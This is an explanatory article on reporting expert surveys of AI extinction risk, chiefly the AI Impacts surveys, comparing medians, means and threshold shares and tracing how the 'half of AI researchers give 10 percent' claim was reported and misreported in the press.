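# Reporting expert surveys on AI extinction risk: medians, means and extreme answers

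## How the surveys ask about extinction, and what the answers look like

In expert surveys on AI extinction risk, AI researchers estimate how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or do it comparable, permanent harm. The best-known series began in 2016. The answers vary so widely that anyone reporting them has to choose a summary, and two honest summaries of the same answers can differ by a factor of three.

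In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the most general version of the question. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 percent of them gave 10 percent or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the raw data to compare the researchers with 241 language models, and found that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, while the full range was 0 to 100. A journalist could correctly report "5 percent", "16 percent" or "almost half give at least 10 percent".

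### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues choose whom to invite by publication record. For the 2022 round they invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 people took part. For 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose email address they could find, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, or 15 percent of those with a working address. Authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as the NeurIPS and ICML authors, so including them does not invalidate comparisons between the two rounds.

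The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. To qualify, a person needed only a recent paper. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are therefore experts in AI research, with no particular record at forecasting.

AI Impacts has also published results from the 2024 round, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round is still the larger, and anyone can download its anonymised answers. Kauk used them to work out the range from 0 to 70 percent.

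### Two ways of asking

The 2023 survey asked about extinction in two places. Every respondent got the outcome question, which asks them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", for which the survey's example is that people flourish much more than before, and the worst is "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. Two milder outcomes and a neutral one lie in between. The percentage a respondent gives the worst outcome is taken as their answer on extinction risk.

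Near the end of the survey came a direct question, which wants a single probability. Here the software picked one of three versions at random:

- Question 1, the general one, is about the chance that "future AI advances" will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (from here on, "extinction or similar"). About half of the respondents got it.
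- Question 2 names a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and went to about a quarter.
- Question 3 is question 1 with a time limit, "within the next 100 years". It went to the remaining quarter, and AI Impacts used it for the first time in 2023.

All of these questions cover more than everyone dying. A future in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens would count as "extinction or similar". In the outcome question, extinction is only an example of something extremely bad, so a respondent could have had a lasting global tyranny in mind. Only the hundred-year version has a deadline. Reports that shorten the answers to "the chance that AI kills everyone" claim somewhat more than the researchers said.

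Because respondents were assigned a version at random, the three groups should hold about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so any large difference between their answers has to come from the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also uses the answers to one version to support the answers to another. Somebody who gives a 5 percent chance for the next hundred years should give at least 5 percent for all of future time, so a median of 5 percent on question 3 sets a floor for the median on question 1.

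Because each participant saw only one of the three versions, the hundred-year question drew 655 answers from a survey of 2,778 people. This has led to the mistaken conclusion that three quarters of the respondents refused to answer it. The three versions together drew answers from 2,637 people, or 95 percent of participants, and 97 percent answered the outcome question.

On the direct questions, respondents typed in their own number, whereas other surveys offer a menu of ranges. Grace and colleagues then lightly cleaned the answers by removing percent signs, reading entries such as "<20" as 20, and discarding two answers to the extinction questions that were below 0 or above 100.

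### Ten invented answers

The statistics are easier to see on a small group than on 1,321 people. Suppose that ten researchers give the following probabilities of extinction or similar, in percent and in ascending order:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70

The **median** is the middle answer. Ten answers have no single middle one, so by convention the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Both are 5 percent here, so the median is 5 percent.

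The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The ten answers add up to 163, so their mean is 16.3 percent.

A **threshold share** is the percentage of people whose answer is at or above a chosen value. Four of the ten said 10 percent or more, so the threshold share at 10 percent is 40 percent. The share depends on the threshold chosen, since six of the ten said at least 5 percent and two said at least 50 percent.

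A **percentile range** is the interval that holds a stated middle share of the answers. Here the middle 50 percent runs from the median of the lower five answers, 1 percent, to the median of the upper five, 20 percent. Dropping only the lowest and highest answers gives the middle 80 percent, which runs from 0 to 50 percent.

Statisticians often also report the standard deviation, which measures how far answers tend to lie from the mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance). For the ten researchers it is 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. When answers cannot go below zero, a standard deviation that large suggests that a few high answers account for much of the mean.

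Of the ten respondents, the two who said 50 and 70 percent supply 120 of the 163 points in the sum, which gives a mean of 16.3 percent. If the person who said 70 hadn't answered, the mean would be 10.3 percent and the median would still be 5. If that person had said 100, the mean would be 19.3 percent and the median would still be 5. Moving an answer further from the middle doesn't change the median as long as the answer stays on the same side.

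The other statistics are also sensitive to changes in a single answer. If the person who said 10 had said 9, the mean would fall by a tenth of a point and the median would stay the same, but the threshold share would drop from 40 to 30 percent. If one of the two people who said 5 had said 10, the median would rise from 5 to 7.5, while the mean would rise only to 16.8. The median is therefore stable when answers far from the middle change, but not always when answers near the middle do.

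The ten answers are invented but close to the real ones. For question 1 in 2023, the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of 23 points and a middle 50 percent 19 points wide, the same as in the panel. The main difference is the threshold share, which was 47 percent among the real researchers and 40 percent in the panel.

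### Why the mean lies above the median

Answers like these form a **skewed distribution**. Most cluster at the low end, and a minority of widely spread high answers, called the **upper tail**, pulls the mean above the median. This happens partly because a person who disagrees with a median of 5 percent can go at most 5 points lower but up to 95 points higher.

Müller and Bostrom also found a gap between the median and the mean when they asked about dates in an earlier expert survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be as likely as not to exist. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They attributed the gap to the scale, which let respondents pick years as late as 5000 but none before 2012.

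However, the floor at zero skews the answers only when most of them are near it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of question 1 by choosing among ranges. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. Because the answers were centred near the middle of the scale, there was almost no gap between the median and the mean, and a reporter's choice between them would have mattered much less. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their answers don't show what AI researchers think.

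### The 2023 results

It makes a considerable difference for the AI researchers. The table gives the 2023 figures for the outcome question and the three direct questions, from the paper and its preprint.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome question ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Question 1 (general) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
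| Question 2 (inability to control AI) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Question 3 (within 100 years) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean is above the median in every row, by 4 points on the outcome question and by 9 to 11 on the direct ones. (Largely the same people produced the 9 percent and the 16.2 percent, so that difference is an effect of how AI Impacts put the question.)

The published figures for question 1 show roughly where the mean of 16.2 percent comes from. Half of the answers are 5 percent or lower, so they contribute at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and the other half contributes at least 13.7. The middle 90 percent of answers ends at 70 percent, so about one researcher in twenty, or some 66 out of 1,321, answered 70 percent or more. Their answers contribute at least 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 points, over a fifth of the mean. At the low end, roughly one in twenty or more answered 0.

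AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the means and medians for all five outcomes in the outcome question. From best outcome to worst, the means are 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent, which add up to 100 because each respondent's answers do. The medians are 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, which add up to 75, so no respondent could have given that set of answers. Each median fairly describes the answers about one outcome, but the five together do not make up a forecast.

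### Round numbers

People who type in their own probability mostly choose a round number, such as 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent. This bunching is called **heaping**, and it shows in several of the results. The medians are exactly 5 or exactly 10. The middle 50 percent of answers spans 19 points for question 1 and 29 points for question 2, which would fit ranges of 1 to 20 and 1 to 30. On the outcome question, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad result a probability of at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave it at least 10. So a fifth of all respondents answered at least 5 but less than 10, and presumably most of them typed 5.

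Because many answers heap at exactly 10%, the group who answered more than 10% is smaller than the group who answered at least 10%. Grace and colleagues use both descriptions for the people in the last column of the table. The running text of their paper says they estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, while the abstract and the caption of the chart that shows these shares say 10% or higher. In the panel of ten researchers, four answered at least 10% and three answered more than 10%.

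The preprint's figure of 51.4 percent for question 2 must include people who answered exactly 10 percent, so "at least 10 percent" is the correct description. The question received 661 answers, with a median of 10 percent. The median is the 331st answer in order, so at most 330 answers, or 49.9 percent, can be above 10 percent.

The median is also hard to move when many respondents give the same answer. AI Impacts considered a worst case for its own survey, in which the least worried 5 percent of respondents had dropped out before the direct question and the least worried 5 percent of the rest had skipped it. Including those people would move the true median down to what is now the 45th percentile, where the answer is also 5 percent, so the median would not change. But the median would also fail to show a real change of opinion if the middle answer were still 5 percent.

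### Movement between rounds

Something similar may have happened between 2022 and 2023. On the outcome question, the mean probability of an extremely bad result fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median was 5 percent in both years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the same median from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. The median alone would therefore suggest that opinion hadn't changed in seven years, while the mean would suggest that researchers had become about a third less worried in little more than a year.

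The drop is hard to interpret because it does not appear in the answers to the direct questions. The mean for question 1 was 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 in 2023, and for question 2 it went from 20.5 to 19.4. The medians stayed at 5 and 10. The 2022 groups were small (149 and 162 people) and their answers varied widely, so the mean for the group of 149 has a standard error of about 1.8 points (the standard deviation of 22.1 divided by the square root of 149). That is too imprecise to detect a shift of a point or two, but a five-point fall like the one on the outcome question would probably have been visible.

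Other groups have given figures lower than 5 percent. In 2019 a different team put the outcome question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and Grace and colleagues report that its 524 participants gave a median probability of 2 percent to an extremely bad result. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave even lower estimates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

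## Reporting the share of researchers above a threshold

The most widely repeated figure from the AI Impacts survey is a threshold share, the half of AI researchers who give at least a 10 percent chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. It comes from the 2022 round, and by spring 2023 it had appeared in the *New York Times*, in *Time*, and on American television. Most of the popular versions got some detail wrong, and critics have attacked the number itself. Reporting a threshold share still has considerable advantages.

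A threshold share counts researchers instead of averaging their answers. If it includes everyone who answers at least 10 percent, a researcher who answers 99 percent counts the same as one who answers 10, so a few very alarmed people cannot produce a high share by themselves. Respondents also don't need to be precise, since someone who wavers between 20 and 40 percent is counted either way.

The share of researchers above a threshold is better evidence than the mean of how widespread a worry is. Suppose that 16 researchers in 100 were certain of extinction and the other 84 thought it impossible. The mean would be 16 percent, about what it was for question 1 in 2023, and the share who answered 10 percent or more would also be 16 percent. The actual share was 47 percent, so the worry was not confined to a small group.

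News coverage relies heavily on well-known individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for instance, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent. Readers can't tell from such a list whether these people are typical of their field. Grace and colleagues use threshold shares to address that question, and conclude that the concern is "not limited to a small number of experts". AI Impacts argues that the answers are informative even if researchers forecast badly, because many people have assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried. A count of worried people is the natural figure to support that argument.

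### How the claim spread

Grace (2022) published the first version, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, on 4 August 2022. She wrote that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and immediately added that another 25 percent put the chance at zero. Both figures come from the outcome question. For the two direct questions, new that year, she gave only the medians of 5 percent for question 1 and 10 percent for question 2, on human inability to control AI.

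If the median is 10 percent, about half of the answers are 10 percent or higher. A writer could therefore arrive at a headline about half of all researchers either by rounding up the 48 percent from the outcome question or by restating the median of question 2. Later versions mixed the two.

Grace returned to the 48 percent figure in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (March 2023). She warned that "median 5%" does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, and pointed out that nearly half gave such an outcome a probability of 10 percent or more.

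Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk on the dangers of AI. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction from "our inability to control AI" at 10 percent or higher, and compared this to boarding an aeroplane that half its engineers distrust. The mention of control shows that the figure came from question 2. Harris left out the survey's alternative to extinction, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and attributed the figure to AI researchers in general, although it covered only the people who answered that question.

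Raskin's figure was different when the two appeared on NBC Nightly News later that month. *Transcript* (WilliamKiely, 2023) records the presenter, Lester Holt, saying that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This was the most accurate of the popular versions, since it gave the right share and followed the outcome question almost word for word.

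The *New York Times* version, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), followed on 24 March. It opened with the aeroplane analogy and then described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, half of whom, it said, gave a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction. It restored the disempowerment clause in brackets but dropped the inability to control AI. The resulting wording describes question 1, for which the claim is slightly false. That question had 149 answers and a median of 5 percent, so at least 75 people answered 5 percent or less and at most 74, or 49.7 percent, could have answered 10 percent or more. The article also misdescribed the respondents, because AI Impacts had invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, regardless of their employer.

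A month later the physicist Max Tegmark dropped both qualifications in an essay for *Time*, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of "causing human extinction", and asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers had said the same about an asteroid. Later in the essay he changed this to half of "all" AI researchers. The technology news site Futurism quoted the claim as written.

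Finally, the entertainment site BroBible dropped the threshold too. It headlined its report on the talk *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, though the article quoted Harris in full. The headline sounds more alarming than the original, but it understates the share if "could" means any chance above zero. Only a quarter of respondents in 2022 had answered zero for an extremely bad outcome, so the share was about 75 percent.

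AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists places that cited the survey. By May 2023 the list included nine pieces in the press, five of them in the *New York Times*.

### The 162 respondents

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in her newsletter that spring and was unconvinced. On 9 May Mathias Sundin followed with *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), which treats the claim as a factoid, something assumed or invented that people repeat as fact. Both objected that only 162 people answered question 2, and that 81 of them gave 10 percent or more. Anyone who read in the *New York Times* that half of "over 700" researchers gave this answer would have pictured at least 350 people, more than four times the actual number.

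This correction to the article is right. The 700 must refer to the 738 people who took part in the survey, and no question about extinction had that many answers. Even the outcome question had only 559.

The 162 answers are enough to support "about half", but not to distinguish 50 percent from 45. As in 2023, the survey software chose at random who would see question 2, so the 162 are a random sample of the people who got that far. The standard error of a share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For a share of one half and 162 answers, it is 3.9 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual margin of error, so the share among everyone who might have received the question was probably between 42 and 58 percent.

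The 48 percent figure from the outcome question gives independent support. It represents about 268 of 559 people, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way. This is the stronger reply to Sundin and Mitchell because it does not depend on the small group or on the wording about control.

However, the 2022 figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Random assignment protects against differences between the groups who saw different questions, but not against bias from people who quit before reaching any of them. Only 73 percent of participants finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95 percent in 2023. If all 179 participants who didn't answer the outcome question would have answered below 10 percent, the true share would be 268 out of 738, or 36 percent. If they would all have answered 10 percent or higher, it would be 61 percent. There is no sign that anything so extreme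 happened.

The count of 81 doesn't fit easily with a median of 10 percent. With 162 answers, the median is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If exactly 81 people gave 10 percent or more, the 81st answer in ascending order was below 10, so the median could be 10 only if the 82nd was equally far above it, as with answers of 5 and 15. Then nobody would have answered exactly 10, which is hard to believe because people tend to give round numbers. Either AI Impacts rounded the median up or the real count was a little over 81. In neither case do the critics' figures overstate the share.

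Some doubts about the claim go beyond arithmetic. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the concern that researchers show in public as "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from their own work. One commenter replied that the survey might not support the claim. The mismatch is worth noting because a threshold share records only which side of a line people chose. Someone who typed 10 after a few seconds' thought counts the same as someone who is deeply worried about the risk.

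### The claim in 2023

The next round was nearly four times as large, so it is a better test of the claim than any argument about the 162 respondents. The share who gave a probability of 10 percent or more was 51 percent for question 2, 47 percent for question 1, 41 percent for question 3 and 38 percent for the outcome question. "Half" is therefore correct for one of the four wordings, the one Harris used.

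Chance does not explain the shortfall in the others. The standard error for question 1 is 1.4 points, so 50 percent is just over two standard errors away. For the outcome question, the standard error is 0.9 points and the share is 12 points below 50 percent. "Nearly half" is a fair description of question 1, and "about two in five" of question 3 and the outcome question. The version broadcast on NBC had been the most faithful in 2022 but had lost the most accuracy by the end of 2023, because the share on the outcome question had fallen from 48 to 38 percent.

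Question 2 is also an awkward basis for a general claim. It covers only one route to extinction or similar, so a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability than question 1, which covers every route that runs through AI. But the group that received question 2 gave higher answers in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be noise between small random groups or the tendency to find a more detailed story more likely. Grace added that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10, so a few people could shift it from one to the other. The 47 percent is the better figure for a reporter who wants one share for extinction or similar from any kind of AI advance. Combining the answers to the three direct questions happens to give the same share, about 1,230 people out of 2,637.

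Grace and colleagues chose to report a range in their abstract, from 38 to 51 percent "depending on how we asked", rather than a single figure. A range makes a duller headline, but articles for a general audience can still report it accurately. When the preprint came out, BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* quoted the range and included the threshold, an improvement on the site's headline about the talk.

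### Choosing the threshold

Somebody has to decide where to draw the line, and the survey does not settle it. The answers to the 2022 outcome question allow for several quite different headlines:

| Threshold | Share of the 559 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Anything above 0% | 75% |
| 5% or more | at least 50% |
| 10% or more | 48% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

A writer could try to alarm people by reporting that three quarters of researchers don't rule out an extremely bad outcome, or to calm them by reporting that 91 percent think it less likely than not, or that a quarter see no chance of it. "Most researchers put the risk below 10 percent" and "nearly half put it at 10 percent or more" are equally true, since both describe how the answers divide at 10 percent.

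Trends also depend on the threshold. AI Impacts highlighted that the share of respondents who gave a probability of 50 percent or more had risen from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The median did not change over that period, so a reporter who tracked only the median would have missed the tripling.

When the median falls exactly on the threshold, two claims that seem opposite can both be true. For question 2 in 2023, the median was 10 percent. About 340 of the 661 respondents answered 10 percent or more, so "half say at least 10 percent" is true. But at least 331 answered 10 percent or less, so "half say at most 10 percent" is also true. The two groups overlap because everyone who answered exactly 10 percent belongs to both. At least about ten people gave that answer, and probably many more.

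The 10 percent threshold was arguably an innocent choice. Many respondents gave that round number themselves, and AI Impacts kept the threshold in 2023, when it produced a less striking figure for the outcome question. Grace and colleagues also reported the share of respondents who answered 5 percent or more. The safest protection against a biased choice is to set the threshold before seeing the answers and use it in every later round. A reporter who already has the results can't do that, but can give the shares at two thresholds when giving only one would look suspicious.

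A survey can ask a yes-or-no question instead of choosing a numerical threshold, but the threshold then depends on the wording. Grace and colleagues report that Julian Michael and colleagues did this in 2022 with researchers in computational linguistics. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent of 327 respondents agreed. One respondent may call a 1 percent chance plausible while another requires 20 percent, so the 36 percent figure is the share of respondents whose estimates met their own unstated thresholds.

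### "At least" and "more than"

Changing two words can also change the share considerably. The running text of the 2025 paper slips from "at least" to "greater than", which excludes the many respondents who answered exactly 10. The slip would hardly matter if answers were spread evenly along the scale.

In 2022, 62 of the 162 respondents to question 2 gave 20 percent or more, by one reader's count of the public data. If 81 gave at least 10 percent, only 19 answered from 10 up to just under 20, and most of those presumably typed 10. So the share above 10 percent is between 38 and 50 percent, and probably close to 38. Changing "at least 10 percent" to "more than 10 percent" would therefore probably turn "half of researchers" into "about two in five".

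For question 1 in 2023, the published figures give a wider range for the share who answered more than 10 percent. The 75th percentile seems to have been 20 percent, so at least a quarter of respondents answered more than 10. At most 47 percent did, since that is the share who answered at least 10. "Nearly half" could therefore shrink by as much as 22 points, and the exact drop can be calculated only from the individual answers, which AI Impacts has put online.

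The same label causes a bigger problem in the paper's appendix. One table gives the share of respondents who put more than 10 percent on an extremely bad outcome as 71 percent among the 1,113 who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 34 percent among the 621 who had thought about them little. The next table gives the median for those who had thought more as 5 percent. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same group, because when 71 percent of a group answer above 10 percent, the group's median is above 10 percent too. The shares also conflict with the survey's totals. They imply that the two groups contain about 1,001 people above 10 percent, but the whole survey had only about 1,028 at 10 percent or higher, which would leave fewer than 30 among the other 970 respondents. The label, the percentages or the grouping must be wrong, and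 a reporter who wants to write "71 percent of those who have thought hardest about it" should check the raw data first.

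## Reporting the median

A threshold share is the share of respondents whose answers reach or exceed a chosen value, such as 10 percent. The median is the value that half of the respondents reach or exceed. Reporting it doesn't require choosing a threshold, so no one can pick a threshold to suit a story.

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both lead with the median when they summarise the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues list the tournament's medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0.38 percent for superforecasters, 3 percent for AI experts and 4.75 percent for experts on existential risk in general.

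When the number of answers is odd, the median is an answer that somebody gave. Question 1 had 1,321 answers in 2023, so the median is the 661st in ascending order, which put the chance at 5 percent. The mean, 16.2 percent, may not match anyone's answer.

### Stray answers

The usual argument for the median is that a few extreme or careless answers can't move it. For example, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the AI Impacts survey's questions about dates. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every human occupation. Their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000. Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" as 100 million years, and about 390 people saw this version of the question, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce a mean of about that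 size.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had planned to combine researchers' forecasts of dates by averaging the probabilities. They switched to a method based on medians, partly because it is less sensitive to outliers and partly because of evidence that it is more accurate.

The argument is weaker for extinction, because a probability can't go above 100 percent. If one of the 1,321 respondents to question 1 meant 0 and typed 100, the mean would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Thirteen such mistakes would raise it by about one point. Mistakes at the low end matter even less. AI Impacts suspects that many people who typed 0 or 1 percent meant a tiny fraction of a percent, and points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean.

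Adamczewski also uses the median for dates, but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He chose it for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year produces the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

### The dropout bound

A better argument for the median is that it allows worst-case calculations about missing answers. In her worst case for the 2023 survey, in the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace assumes that the least concerned 5 percent of participants drop out and the least concerned 5 percent of the rest skip the direct question.

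Suppose 1,000 people start the survey and the 50 least concerned leave, so 950 answer the outcome question. The true median is roughly the answer of the 500th person out of 1,000, counting up from the least concerned. That person is now 450th out of 950, at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If the next 48 least concerned people skip the direct question, the same person is 402nd out of 902, at about the 45th percentile. In general, if a fraction *d* of the answers is missing and all the missing answers belong at the bottom, the true median is at position (0.5 − *d*) / (1 − *d*) among the recorded answers.

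Grace gives the two positions as the 47.5th and 45th percentiles. The answer at both is still 5 percent, so even this much dropout would not have changed either median. (She pooled the three direct questions for this purpose.)

The median for the outcome question would hold with considerably more missing answers. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8 percent of the question's 2,704 respondents, or about 1,563 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The other 1,141 gave it less. It would take about 420 more answers, all below 5 percent, to pull the median down, and only 74 participants didn't answer.

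The 2022 round has no such margin. If the 179 participants who did not answer the outcome question were the least concerned of all, the true median would be at the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of those answers were 0, so the calculation shows only that the true median would be above 0 and no higher than 5.

The bound also works much better in one direction than the other. On question 1 in 2023, about 620 people answered 10 percent or more and about 700 answered less. If the missing people had been the most concerned instead of the least, about 80 of them would have been enough to raise the median to around 10 percent. Grace's assumptions imply about 140 missing people for this question. That many would leave the median at 5 percent if they were the least concerned, as in her scenario, but would double it if they were the most concerned.

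The mean can be bounded too, since answers must be between 0 and 100. If the missing respondents had all answered 0, the mean for question 1 would fall from 16.2 to 14.6 percent, but the median wouldn't change. Neither calculation covers the 85 percent of invited researchers who didn't take part.

### Three rounds at 5 percent

The median is stable, so it is hard to distort but also slow to reflect real changes. The table shows results for the outcome question over three rounds, using figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts.

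| Outcome question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely good", median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely good", mean | 27% | 24% | 23% |

The median probability that researchers gave to good outcomes halved after 2016, while the median for bad outcomes stayed the same. The means show nearly the opposite pattern, with the probability of good outcomes falling a little and that of bad outcomes rising by half before falling back. Grace and colleagues cite the medians when they write that researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic between 2016 and 2022.

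Other figures support the view that fears really eased between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10 percent or more fell by ten points. The most pessimistic group also shrank or became less pessimistic. In 2022, 9 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 50 percent or more, while in 2023 only about one in ten gave it 25 percent or more.

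The median did not reflect any of this because so many respondents answered exactly 5 percent. The median is 5 as long as fewer than half of the answers are below 5 and fewer than half are above it, no matter how those other answers are spread.

The median was also close to changing in 2022. About 268 of the 559 respondents answered 10 percent or more, and 280 such answers would have raised the median to at least 10 percent. If about a dozen more people had answered 10 percent instead of 5, AI Impacts would have reported that the median had doubled since 2016, and a year later that it had halved.

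For the same reason, matching medians are weak evidence that two groups agree. Grace and colleagues split the 2023 answers to the outcome question by workplace, by region of undergraduate study and by how much people had thought about the issue. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all seven groups they list. AI Impacts also shows that people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent on the direct questions, so committed campaigners can't be the reason the overall median is 5 percent. But two groups could have the same median even if very different numbers of people in each answered 20 or 50 percent.

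### From 5 to 10

When the median does move, it tends to jump. Few people answer 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent, so a median that rises above 5 percent is usually 10 percent. In 2023 the median was 5 percent for question 1 and 10 percent for question 2, which makes the second group look twice as worried. The shares who answered 10 percent or more were much closer, at 47 and 51 percent.

The median can jump when very few respondents change their answers. About 340 of the 661 respondents to question 2 answered 10 percent or more. If ten of them had answered 5 percent instead, the median would have dropped below 10 percent. On question 1, about 40 of the 1,321 respondents would have had to switch from 5 to 10 percent to raise the median to 10 percent.

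The order of the two medians looks incoherent, since question 2 covers only one of the routes included in question 1. Grace (2022) attributed it to different people answering the two questions, with the median close to the divide between 5 and 10. The medians of two random groups with nearly the same opinions could easily fall on different sides of that divide.

This explained the 2022 data well, with 149 and 162 answers. It is less complete after the much larger 2023 round, in which the medians were again 5 and 10. The 4.4-point gap between the shares at 10 percent has a standard error of about 2.4, so chance could just about account for it. The 3.2-point gap between the means has a standard error of 1.2, so it is hard to attribute to chance. The divide between 5 and 10 explains why a small difference appears as a doubling of the median, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.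 The wording of question 2 may also have raised the answers a little.

Comparisons between smaller groups need the same caution. On the direct questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10 percent among respondents who had graduated in Asia and 5 percent among those who had graduated in Europe or North America. This could reflect a large difference of opinion, or a small one that was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the other. People who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9 percent, a rare case of a median falling between the two popular answers.

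The median resists outliers, but it can still be imprecise. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had few AI experts, and the 95 percent confidence interval around their median of 3 percent runs from 0.49 to 10 percent. A headline that they are eight times as worried as the superforecasters would depend on a median that could plausibly be a sixth as large or three times as large.

### Medians that do not add up to 100

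Another weakness of medians is that they may not add up to 100 percent across the possible outcomes. On the outcome question, the five medians from 2023 add up to only 75 percent. So do those from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 373 people answered the question, including some recontacted from the 2016 survey. The 2019 medians were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

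In 2022 the gap was wider still. The five medians were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, which add up to only 60.

Three invented researchers and three outcomes are enough to show what happens:

| | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher A | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Researcher C | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 15% | 10% |

Each researcher's answers add up to 100, but the medians add up to only 55. Each median comes from a different researcher, with C giving the middle answer on the good outcome, A on the neutral one and B on the bad one. The total falls 45 points short because none of the three high answers (80, 80 and 60) is the middle answer in its column.

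The same thing happened in 2022. The median was 14 points below the mean for "extremely good" and 9 points below it for "extremely bad", but only 3 points below it for "more or less neutral". A list of medians therefore makes researchers' expectations look less extreme than they are.

For this reason it is misleading to write that "AI researchers believe there is a 5 percent chance" of extinction. The medians for the five outcomes don't add up to 100 percent, as the probabilities in a single shared opinion would have to. The researchers also never met to agree on a figure, and few of them answered 5 percent. On the outcome question in 2023, only about a fifth of respondents gave an answer from 5 to just under 10 percent. "The middle respondent said 5 percent" is accurate, though some journalists have misread that too.

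Rescaling the medians so that they add up to 100 doesn't solve the problem. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years, but rescaling would make it 8.3 percent in 2022 and 6.7 percent in 2023. The apparent fall would come entirely from changes in the medians for the other outcomes.

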